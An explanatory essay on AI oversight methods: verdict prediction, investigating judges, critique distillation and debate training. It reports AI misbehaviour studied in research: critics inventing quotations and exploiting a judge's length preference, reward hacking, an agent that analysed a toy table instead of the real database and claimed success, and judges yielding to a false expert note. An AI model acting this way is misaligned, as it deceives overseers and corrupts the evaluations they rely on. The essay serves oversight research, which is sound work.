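The proposal assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question. A pass-or-fail verdict is this kind of answer. An assistant that reports "pass" leaves the reviewer with all her work still to do, unless it also explains its reasons, which are easier to check than to write.

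The reviewer must also divide the evaluation into parts that together cover everything she cares about. If no part covers date formats, the new agent might do anything with the dates. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the division and another could look for omissions.

### How errors build up

Each round's model becomes the assistant in the next round, so its mistakes can enter the verdicts that the next model is trained on. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether these errors accumulate.

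The permutation task allows a simple calculation, with invented error rates. Suppose the model answers questions about one shuffle correctly 99% of the time. For two shuffles, the overseer needs two correct subanswers, and the newly trained model then reproduces the overseer's answer correctly 99% of the time. If errors are independent and never cancel out, accuracy after each doubling is

new accuracy = 0.99 × (old accuracy)²

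This gives an accuracy of 97.0% for two shuffles, 93.2% for four, 86.0% for eight, 73.2% for sixteen and 53.1% for thirty-two. The error rate grows from 1% to 47% in five rounds. With an error of 0.1% at each step, accuracy at thirty-two shuffles would still be 93.9%, so a small improvement in each predictor makes a large difference after several rounds.

In the actual experiments, however, accuracy fell only slightly from one level of difficulty to the next. The calculation holds the 1% fixed, but training can keep reducing it. Christiano and colleagues also made the questions harder only once the model could predict at least 85% of the answers in its current training data.

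Leike and colleagues suggest using several assistants instead of one. Suppose the overseer puts each subquestion to three models and accepts an answer that at least two give. If their errors are independent, accuracy stays at about 98.9% up to thirty-two shuffles, because two models are rarely wrong at once. But if all three make the same mistakes, as LLM judges often do, accuracy drops back to 53.1%.

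Some remedies aim to stop bad answers from spreading. In the amplification experiments, the overseer program returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, so the model could learn that an answer was missing instead of learning a wrong one. Subanswers came from a running average of recent versions of the model, which seemed to make training more stable in early tests. The researchers kept training the imitation overseer on new decisions by the real one, because the subanswers it had to respond to changed as the model improved. Leike and colleagues propose training agents to look for mistakes, and training all the agents jointly so that each one practices on the kind of work it will have to assess.

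Hubinger considers adding an inspection before each new model becomes the target for further training. A person, assisted by the previous model, would examine the new one for deceptive or otherwise dangerous behavior. Together they are at least as capable as anything the new model learned to imitate, but the new model may have surpassed that by compressing what it learned. Even a stronger inspector might miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Hubinger also notes that the person need not take part every time, and that the model could stand in for her more often when it is confident. This would save labor, but she would be least likely to see the mistakes the model was confident about.

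### Training a model to work as if it had read a critique

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) compressed a different kind of oversight, the written critique. They had a weaker model comment on a stronger model's answers. The critic had to point the stronger model in a useful direction, for example by noting a missing condition, but did not have to solve the problem or reach a verdict. It saw only the problem and the answer, so it added reasoning but no new evidence.

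Critiques helped even without any training, though bad ones could cancel the benefit. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, letting the stronger model revise its answer after reading a critique raised its first-attempt accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

The researchers then tried to build this improvement into the model with a method they call on-policy critique distillation. The model writes several answers to each problem, the critic critiques each one, and the model revises them. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. For each critique that passes, the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to every next token of its original answer with and without the critique in view. Training moves the probabilities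 without the critique toward those with it. "On-policy" means that the model learns from its own latest answers, so each epoch (one pass through the training problems) can address its current mistakes.

On IFEval, average accuracy over eight attempts rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74% and ended at 68.69%. That is about two-thirds of the gain from live critiques, although the two experiments used different sampling settings and the critic had received extra training in between. Results on science questions were weaker. With a smaller pair of models, 129 training questions and 121 test questions, accuracy rose from 38.22% to 42.67% at the best epoch but finished at 39.26%. Picking the best epoch by its score on the test questions also makes the method look better than it is.

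The filter is a larger problem for oversight. The developer needs an answer key or some other reliable check to know whether a revised answer is correct, but the paper concerns tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge. For a migration, filtering would require the verdict that the reviewer has yet to reach.

The method also trains the policy, the model that does the work, rather than a judge. The trained agent may write better migrations without waiting for comments, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept them. To get a verdict predictor in the same way, a developer would train a judge to reach, without a critique, the same verdict it would reach after reading one. Jin and colleagues did not try this.

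## What is lost when the process would have run a test or looked something up?

A judge trained to work as if it had read a critique still lacks the results of any tests or searches that a full review would have run. Researchers can measure how much accuracy is lost by having judges that only read and judges that can also investigate evaluate the same finished work, provided a program can check whether the work succeeded.

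On some kinds of work, a judge that only reasons does almost as well as one that can run tests or look things up. You et al. collected the scores of five judges that use tools or several rounds of checks, and of three that only reason, on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where each case is a fixed pair of answers. On RM-Bench, only one of the five, TIR-Judge, which can run code as it reasons, beat the judges that only reason. On JudgeBench, none of the five beat the best of the three. The comparison is loose because the judges have different base models, but the result makes sense because the answer to a mathematics question usually contains everything a judge needs to assess it, so tools add little.

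Much of the result of an agent's work lies outside the record of what it did. *AJ-Bench* (2026) contains 516 records of agents working on 155 tasks, which involve web search, files and databases, and graphical interfaces. A judge with access to the agent's environment consistently outperformed one that only read the record.

### A judge that can inspect the computer

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The case file consists of the task, a list of the agent's actions and its last few screenshots. A screenshot taken after the agent clicked "Save" may not show what the saved file contains. The judge therefore works with a probe, a second model that can operate the computer in the state in which the agent left it:

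1. The judge reads the case file and writes three to five checks, which are conditions that must hold if the task succeeded.
2. It marks each check as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If all are satisfied, the verdict is success, and if any is violated, the verdict is failure. In both cases the judge stops.
3. Otherwise, it sends the unresolved checks to the probe, which can click, scroll and open menus for up to 15 steps. The probe has instructions not to finish or repair the agent's work.
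4. The probe returns new marks for the checks, with screenshots as evidence. The judge then gives a verdict or asks for a second and final round.

The wording of a check can determine whether the probe finds the evidence. In one case, the agent had to disable a presentation program's Presenter Console, and no screenshot showed the setting. The trained judge's check named the menu that contains the setting, and the probe found it in two steps. When a check gave only the condition, the probe searched for nine steps and never found it. The judge also needs to recognize when it has seen enough. If a task requires notes on every slide, a single slide without notes proves failure, so the judge doesn't need to look at the rest.

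Wang and colleagues trained the judge and left the probe unchanged. The judge first learned to imitate about 1,270 sessions in which a larger model had reached the correct verdict. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on live computers, where a program checked the final state to determine the correct verdict. The judge had only one attempt at each finished task, because probing can change the computer's state and rerunning the agent may not reproduce that state.

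The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the program's check on three benchmarks. All the judges use the same 4-billion-parameter model. DistRL, DigiRL, ZeroGUI and VAGEN are earlier methods. A "prompted" judge has instructions for investigating but no training in it.

| Judge | Type | Desktop | Mobile | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistRL | Passive | 61.8 | 68.0 | 57.8 | 62.5 |
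| DigiRL | Passive | 63.7 | 68.3 | 57.8 | 63.2 |
| ZeroGUI | Passive | 71.5 | 73.0 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| VAGEN | Investigating, prompted | 65.3 | 70.3 | 56.3 | 64.0 |
| VeriCUA | Investigating, prompted | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| VeriCUA | Investigating, trained | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |

The trained judge scored highest on all three benchmarks, although its training covered only desktop tasks. But VAGEN, which can also inspect the live computer, did slightly worse on average than ZeroGUI, which can't. The comparison favors ZeroGUI a little, since its score comes from a majority vote of four readings while the other scores are averages of four separate runs. Even so, being able to inspect the computer helps little if the judge hasn't learned what to inspect. Using a larger model didn't solve this problem either, as GPT-5.4 averaged 68.1% in the prompted VeriCUA role, slightly below the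 4-billion-parameter model.

### How much of the gain comes from new evidence?

Wang and colleagues switched off the probe for the judge they had already trained, which lowered its agreement on desktop tasks from 82.0% to 74.1%. They did not train a second judge on the same outcomes without ever giving it the probe, which would have been the cleanest test.

That drop of 7.9 points overstates the value of the evidence. The judge had learned to answer "uncertain" to request a check, and without the probe every such answer counts as wrong. Only these cases reach the probe, so they must make up at least 7.9% of the total. If the judge had guessed on them and been right half the time, it would have recovered at least about 4 points, so the evidence itself would account for at most about 4.

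Training mattered at least as much. With the probe switched off, the trained judge did about as well on desktop tasks as the untrained judge did with the probe (73.7%). Passive judges also miss evidence they have been given. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) had a model judge whether an agent's screenshots supported its answer, which can be determined from the screenshots alone. The judge agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time when it worked from the raw images, and 89% to 97% of the time when it first extracted the visible text and details and judged from those. Some of the passive judges' errors in the table are probably of this kind, and better reading could remove them.

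A judge also has to learn when a check is worth making, and the reward determines what it learns. Wang and colleagues gave their judge 1.0 for a correct verdict without probing and 0.7 for a correct verdict after probing. A wrong verdict cost 0.7 without probing and 0.3 after it. Let p be the chance that an immediate verdict is right, and q the chance that a verdict after probing is right. The average rewards are

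without probing: p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

with probing: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

Even if probing always revealed the truth, it would earn only 0.7. An immediate verdict earns more than that whenever p is above about 0.82.

In the migration example, careful reading left 950 similar reports, of which 900 described sound migrations. An immediate "pass" is right 94.7% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.91. A judge trained with these rewards would therefore learn to pass all 950 without opening a file, missing all 50 bad migrations even though it had the tools to find them. To make probing worthwhile, the developer would have to raise the penalty for a wrong immediate verdict from 0.7 to more than 4.7. The original rewards suit tasks that agents often fail, but are dangerous when failures are rare and serious.

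When Wang and colleagues used the trained judge's verdicts as the reward for training an agent, the judge tried to probe in only 4.3% of cases, and 81.4% of its verdicts were correct. The agent's success rate within four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. With ZeroGUI's passive verdicts as the reward, it rose to 45.4%.

### Reading code and running tests

In software, predicting whether a fix works can be compared directly with testing it. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, each with hidden tests of whether a proposed fix works. The paper's coding agent solved 34.4% of the problems on its first attempt. When it wrote 26 fixes for each problem, at least one was correct for 64.4% of them, so a judge that picked a correct fix whenever there was one would have nearly doubled the success rate.

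They built two judges to make the choice. One was a verdict predictor that read the problem, the finished fix, and, like *SWE-RM*, the record of the agent's work, then output the probability that the fix was correct. The other was a testing system that explored the project's code, wrote new tests, and ran them on every fix along with the project's existing tests. As the number of fixes grew, both soon leveled off, the predictor at 42.8% of problems solved and the testing system at 43.7%.

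The predictor and testing together reached 51.0%. The combined method keeps only the fixes that the predictor scores highest and ranks them by how many tests they pass, using the predictor's score to break ties. Compared with the agent's first attempt, the predictor alone added 8.4 points, testing alone added 9.3, and the combination added 16.6. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the predictor and the tests mostly failed on different problems.

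Testing fell short because a test helps to choose between two fixes only if one passes and the other fails, and for most problems fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated the best-ranked correct fix from the best-ranked incorrect one. Many tests did not reproduce the original bug, so the broken code passed them. Others contained bugs, so even the correct solution failed them. For a small share of problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning that an incorrect fix passed them and a correct one failed.

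The agent's own commentary could also sway the predictor. Jain and colleagues examined a failed attempt that the predictor had accepted, and found that the model gave the most attention to the agent's claims of success, such as "Great! The fix works." This is a single example, but they also report that a predictor trained on the fixes alone reached only 37.6%, and conclude that the full predictor relied heavily on the agent's commentary. However, the record also contains the output of commands that the agent ran, which is real evidence about the fix, so some of the predictor's reliance on the record may have been justified.

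These scores date from early 2025, and the agent was built on a model from 2024. Even then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3% of the problems without choosing among many attempts. The percentages therefore don't show what agents can do now, and newer models may also write tests that distinguish better between fixes.

### Investigating the task instead of the output

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* describes a compromise in which an agent investigates each problem once and a second model judges each fix without running anything. The agent explores the project's code before it sees any fix, then writes a checklist whose items are weighted 1, 2 or 3. The items state, for example, which files a fix should change, what the problem description requires, and that the fix must not weaken the existing tests. The second model reads each fix and marks every item as met or not met.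 The score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items, so a fix that meets items with weights 3, 3 and 1 but fails one with weight 2 scores 7/9, or about 0.78.

The test used SWE-bench Verified, with 16 fixes per problem from each of two coding models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists and GPT-5 applied them. For the weaker coding model, choosing a fix by checklist solved 40.6% of the problems, compared with 37.1% when GPT-5 judged the fixes without a checklist, 33.6% when the fixes were run against tests Claude had written, and 22.6% for random choice. For the stronger model, the figures were 54.2%, 50.2%, 49.0% and 39.6%. In both cases, reading the fixes worked better than running generated tests on them. These results also reflect the models of their time, late 2025. The judges saw the finished fixes but not the agents' records, partly because of the finding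 that an agent's commentary can sway a verdict.

The method saves money because one investigation serves all 16 fixes. But the investigation only produces evidence about the task, so the judge can't learn from it what a particular fix does when it runs. For the migration, an agent could inspect the old database in advance, discover that it stores dates in two formats, and add "converts both date formats" to the checklist. A passive judge could then look for the conversion in the migration script, but it still couldn't tell whether the dates in the new database are right.

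A checklist can also be wrong. The researchers examined fixes that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7, and had GPT-5 sort the objections behind the low scores. It classed 54% as useful, mostly because the fix had missed the root cause or an unusual case that the tests did not cover. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. This split is rough because GPT-5 had also applied the checklists, so it was partly assessing its own judgments.

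### When a judge finds the facts and rules against them

Even a judge that gathers the decisive evidence may not act on it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the full records of agents' work, along with tools to run code, query databases, open files or search the web. Each model judged about 980 cases three times, and its majority answer counted as its verdict. The researchers then repeated the process with one added sentence, which falsely stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

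| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy when the note contradicted every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 62.8% |

These investigating judges were wrong in roughly a quarter of cases even without a misleading note. Adding the note made the most accurate judge the least accurate. Sonnet 4.6 may look more resistant than it is, because it produced the work under review in two of the five datasets, including the largest, and may have favored its own output.

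In one case, a database migration, an agent correctly moved 200 customer records. Without the note, the judge counted the rows, checked individual records and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it made the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but still failed the work: "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A panel of three models classified the overturned verdicts and found that in 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's, the judge had likewise reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it.

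In other cases the note changed what the judge investigated. One agent was supposed to analyze a company database of about 300,000 employees, but built a toy table of 12 rows and analyzed that instead. Without a note, the judge queried the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that the work met every requirement, the judge checked only the toy table and rated the work 95% complete.

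The two Claude judges gave up correct verdicts more often in cases where they had taken more investigative steps, though this may only mean that difficult cases take more steps and leave more room for doubt. The two open-weight judges gave up correct verdicts less often in cases where they had taken more steps.

One could object to calling all of this bias, because a confident report from an expert is normally good evidence, and a judge that ignored it would sometimes be wrong. The note also led to corrections of some wrong verdicts, which is why Sonnet's overall accuracy did not fall when the note contradicted every verdict. The objection is weaker in the migration case, where the judge had counted the rows itself and the note identified no specific fault. Brown and colleagues also judged that only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation.

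The simplest remedy they tried was one line in the instructions, which warned Sonnet that earlier reviews may be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. This cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%. (The 18% is higher than the 11% in the table because the researchers calculated it differently or on a different selection of cases.)

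If a developer sends doubtful cases from a verdict predictor to an investigating judge, and the judge sees the predicted verdict, that prediction may act like the expert's note. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 which of several kinds of error a record contained, and told it that an earlier reviewer had already found them all. Sonnet marked 80% of the errors it would otherwise have left unmarked when they described the reviewer as an expert, and 38% when they described it as an earlier LLM judge. It is safer to withhold the prediction until the judge has finished investigating.

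### What outside reviewers can see

Human reviewers are also limited by what they can see. Two reviews of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, illustrate this. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were passive judges, though they had more information than the public.

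The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A predictor with only the public report as its case file would have lacked those examples. Even with the internal version, the reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

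METR had greater access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A predictor trained on published assessments like this one would learn from verdicts whose grounds are largely missing from the text. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to it, both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

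## What do testimony and follow-up questions add to a verdict?

A reviewer can also learn by asking questions. The migration agent may report that it skipped some records, or a second model may report that the script reads every date as month first. Unlike a row count, this testimony comes from a source that may be mistaken or have a stake in the verdict, so the reviewer has to decide how much to trust it.

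Debate turns testimony into a formal procedure. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that a judge can't settle alone. A common version works like this:

1. A model, the solver, answers a question or carries out a task.
2. A critic, often a copy of the same model, argues that the answer is wrong.
3. The solver may reply, and the exchange may continue for several rounds.
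4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and decides whether the answer is correct.
5. During training, the solver earns a higher reward when the judge accepts the answer, and the critic earns a higher reward when the judge rejects it.

In another version, two debaters defend rival answers and the judge picks one. Proponents of both versions hope that a judge who would never have found a flaw can recognize it once somebody points it out. Proofs about idealized debates support this hope, but they make strong assumptions about the judge.

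A critic can contribute information as well as reasoning only if it has seen more than the task and the answer, as when it opens the new database and quotes a row with a garbled date.

### Skipping the debate and automating the judge

The computation for a debate costs money, and human judges cost far more. A developer can save money by skipping the debate or by automating the judge, two measures that are easy to confuse.

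The developer can skip the debate on new work by first holding a few thousand debates, recording the verdicts, and training a model to predict them from the task and the answer alone. This predictor gets no testimony. The developer can instead automate the judge. Models still argue over every answer, but a model reads the transcript and rules in place of a person, so the transcript is part of the judge's case file. In the migration example, an automated judge would get the critic's objection about the dates, while a predictor that skips the debate would get only the report that all tests pass.

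Nearly all the experiments automate the judge. An early paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on people's verdicts and the transcripts they had read. The debaters argued about short stories, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted from them. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, even though the advocate was defending the right answer only half the time. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and better calibrated.

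The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The judge's accuracy was 68% after hearing one consultant, 72% when separate judgments on two opposing consultants were averaged, 75% after reading both consultants together, and 77% with debate. Most of the improvement therefore came from hearing a case for each side, and little from letting the debaters answer each other. The judge was just as accurate on one-round debates, which leave no room for rebuttal.

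Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade made no clear difference. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories as before, and the trained consultants quoted fewer. The judge never saw the stories, so these quotations gave it new evidence. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can weigh testimony, but it doesn't show that the model could judge well without testimony. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers argued that scaling up such oversight requires an AI model of the overseer, but that models were not yet very good at judging or debating.

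An automated judge can have the whole transcript and still respond to it differently from a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development was true. They then showed the judges a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and asked again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their initial accuracy was low partly because the study was designed so that about half the participants held a false belief about the topic. When people heard only one advocate, their accuracy did not improve.

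Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models were already right on most questions before the debate, which left less room for it to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it. The result is still a reason for caution when a developer validates debate with human judges and then replaces them with a model.

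### Training with a critic

The strongest evidence for debate as a training method comes from Kenton and colleagues. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline run, which had no critic, the judge read the problem and the solution, and training ended in reward hacking. In the debate runs, the judge also read a short critique. The model under training wrote both the solutions and the critiques, using different prompts. Both conditions used the same judge, which the researchers never updated.

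The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was *r*, the share of verdicts in which the judge accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. For example, if the judge accepted the solution in six of the eight verdicts, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

To track the judge's performance during training, the researchers compared its verdicts with the correct answers and calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient:

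MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 80% of the time, but its MCC is only about 0.40. A judge that accepted everything would still be right 75% of the time, but its MCC would be 0 by convention. Accuracy would be misleading because a judge that accepts everything becomes more accurate as the solver improves.

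The judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one. The table gives the solver's peak accuracy on problems outside its training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The gain was a modest two points, and the figure for correct answers comes from a single run. After the peak, accuracy stayed nearly as high with debate but fell in the baseline. This difference matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

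Once training ends, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer and drop the rest of the debate. The system therefore doesn't generate critiques for users, although every solution needed one during training. The experiment automated the judge but still ran every debate. In this scheme, people design the debate rules and audit the results.

The researchers also tested whether a weaker judge needs more testimony by turning off the judge's reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, a critique helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more. The reply brought the solver's accuracy close to what the standard judge achieved with a critique alone. With the standard judge, adding the reply did not help.

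Much of this testimony was bad. With the weakened judge, the critic regularly invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues accept that a critic may lie, so long as the solver's first answer improves. They reason that a critic attacks every solution but is more likely to succeed against a flawed one. That may be good enough for a training signal, but it is much less reassuring when a reviewer has to use the transcript to decide whether a particular migration goes live.

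The result also depended on limiting the critic to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every case by exploiting the judge's preference for length, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to fool the judge by default unless the rules restrain it. But 100 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

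Kenton and colleagues compare their findings with less favorable results from concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026). The solver in that work also became more accurate, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their solver could already do at the start, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues consider their own harder problems and more capable models more realistic. However, their early runs without word limits failed in a similar way, so the rules of the debate may matter as much as the models.

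It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many answers to each question and selecting those that scored best with the judge. On programming problems, answers selected by the judge alone scored higher but were less often correct. Adding a critique reversed this decline in correctness. Also selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain, which suggests that a fixed critic might be enough. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. I don't think the two findings directly contradict each other, because picking the best of at most twenty answers puts far less pressure on a judge than a long training run, and the main results cover only 28 questions.

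### How much of the critic's work could a better reader do?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured what each piece of testimony adds to a single verdict. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker one judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree or disagree. The table shows results on 976 programming problems for judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters. The scores are macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally.

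| What the judge reads besides the problem | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler instructions | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Solution and the solver's defense | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Solution and the critic's opening statement | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

For the smaller judge with the original instructions, the solver's defense added 0.031 and the critic's opening statement added 0.185. Further rounds added nothing. Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful error in training because it rewards the solver for bad work.

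The larger judge, which was the same size as the critic, scored 0.801 from the solution alone. Using it in place of the smaller judge recovered about three-quarters of the gain from the critic's opening. Giving the smaller judge simpler instructions recovered nearly half. On these problems, then, the critic was mostly doing reasoning that a better judge could do for itself. The critic's opening still raised the larger judge's score by 0.046.

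Full debate raised the score by 0.14 to 0.16 over the solver's defense alone for three of five pairs of models, although simpler instructions halved one of those gains. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs, where the critic added little because it was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those two pairs also did less of their own checking once they had a critic's opinion. For one of them, gpt-oss-20B, the researchers reviewed a set of correct verdicts and found that it had done its own checking in 82% of them when it heard only the solver, but in 31% after a full debate.

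*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the same split differently, saying that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the judge's capability or the critic's advantage over the judge explains the split.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers trained a model on debate verdicts while hiding the debates from it, and no one else seems to have published such an experiment. The accuracy lost by skipping the debate is therefore unknown.

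The comparison would not be hard to set up. A developer would hold debates on several thousand tasks, record the verdicts, and train two copies of a model to predict them. One copy would read the transcripts, and the other only the tasks and answers. The gap between their error rates on new tasks would show how much the testimony improves a trained predictor's accuracy.

The existing baselines give only a rough idea of the result. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judges that read only the solution had instructions but no training on verdicts. Training would probably improve them, so the difference between 0.661 and 0.846 may overstate the loss. These scores also measure agreement with the truth rather than with a judge's verdicts.

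Kenton and colleagues came closer in a side experiment that trained a model to classify solutions as correct or incorrect without any debate. The model became accurate, but its training labels came from the answer key, which a developer who needs debate doesn't have. They also trained a critic to convince the usual judge of the correct verdict, and it improved slowly. A model can evidently learn which solutions are wrong long before it can convince the judge. A predictor that had learned which solutions are correct would therefore mispredict this judge whenever the judge wasn't convinced of the correct verdict.

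Wrong verdicts may also do more damage than wrong labels usually do. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) analyze a learner that commits to an answer before each debate and afterwards finds out only how the judge ruled. They prove that on some problems, a learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labels, *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. With *d* = 20, five wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 100 mistakes. This is a worst case, but the learner knows what both sides argued, and a predictor trained without transcripts would have less to learn from.

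The loss would also depend on the kind of testimony. It would probably be larger in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, where the quotations were new evidence, than in the mathematics and programming experiments, where a predictor would have everything the critic saw.

### When the next question depends on the last answer

Unlike a critic, who chooses what to say, a reviewer who asks questions can choose what to find out and can change course after each reply. Suppose she asks the migration agent what it did with records that did not fit the new format. The agent replies that it left them out and saved them in a separate file. She asks whose records they are, learns that some belong to customers with open orders, and rejects the migration. If the agent had replied that it converted all the records, she would instead have asked how it read a date such as 03/04/2021, which means March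 4 in some countries and April 3 in others.

Suppose 100 agents submit the same report. Fifty of them left the odd records out, and in ten of those cases the records mattered. The other fifty converted the records, and ten of them garbled the dates. So 80 migrations are sound, and the variance of the verdict given the report is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The answer to the opening question doesn't reduce this variance, because 80% of the migrations are sound in both groups. But the reviewer can use that answer to choose the right follow-up, which settles the case if the agent answers truthfully. A reviewer who always asked whose records were missing as the follow-up would settle only half the cases, leaving an average variance of 0.08.

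She could put both follow-ups on a standard form, but forms like this grow quickly. If every question has two possible answers, and each leads to a different next question, the form for a ten-question interview needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 questions. A judge that reads someone else's transcript can't ask a follow-up that the interviewer missed.

Questions don't help if the answers contain nothing new. In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues let the judge question the debaters between rounds and found no significant effect on accuracy. That judge already had the problem and the full solution. But the migration agent knows what it did with the records, and that information is not in its report.

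Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, tested adaptive questioning on AI characters in a life-simulation game. Game designers had written 32 criteria for how members of a simulated family should behave. One is whether a character who agrees to fetch a coffee actually does so, and another is how a character responds to a broken promise. A recording of ordinary play may contain no such request or promise. The judge therefore joins the game as a family member and brings the situation about, using this loop for each criterion:

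1. It inspects the scene, the characters' relationships and recent events, using tools that cannot change the game.
2. It plans a situation and decides what would count as a pass or a fail.
3. It creates the situation by talking and acting as its character.
4. It observes the other character's reply and later actions.
5. It gives a verdict or goes back to the start with a new approach aimed at the missing evidence.

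The judge may stop only when it has direct evidence from the character it is testing, its verdict and stated confidence are consistent, and more probing is unlikely to change the decision. No level of confidence is enough on its own to end the questioning. If the session runs out of time, a separate step scores the evidence collected so far, and can find it insufficient. To assess whether more probing could change the decision, the judge has to look beyond the next question. In the migration example, a judge that considered only the next question would stop at once, because no answer to the opening question changes the pass rate.

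Questions can also give away the answer. To prevent this, a separate model call checks each move the judge plans and rejects it if it would supply the response that the character is supposed to give. For example, to test whether a parent keeps a child safe, the judge may tell the parent that the child is reaching for a knife, but not that knives are dangerous, because the parent is supposed to recognize that.

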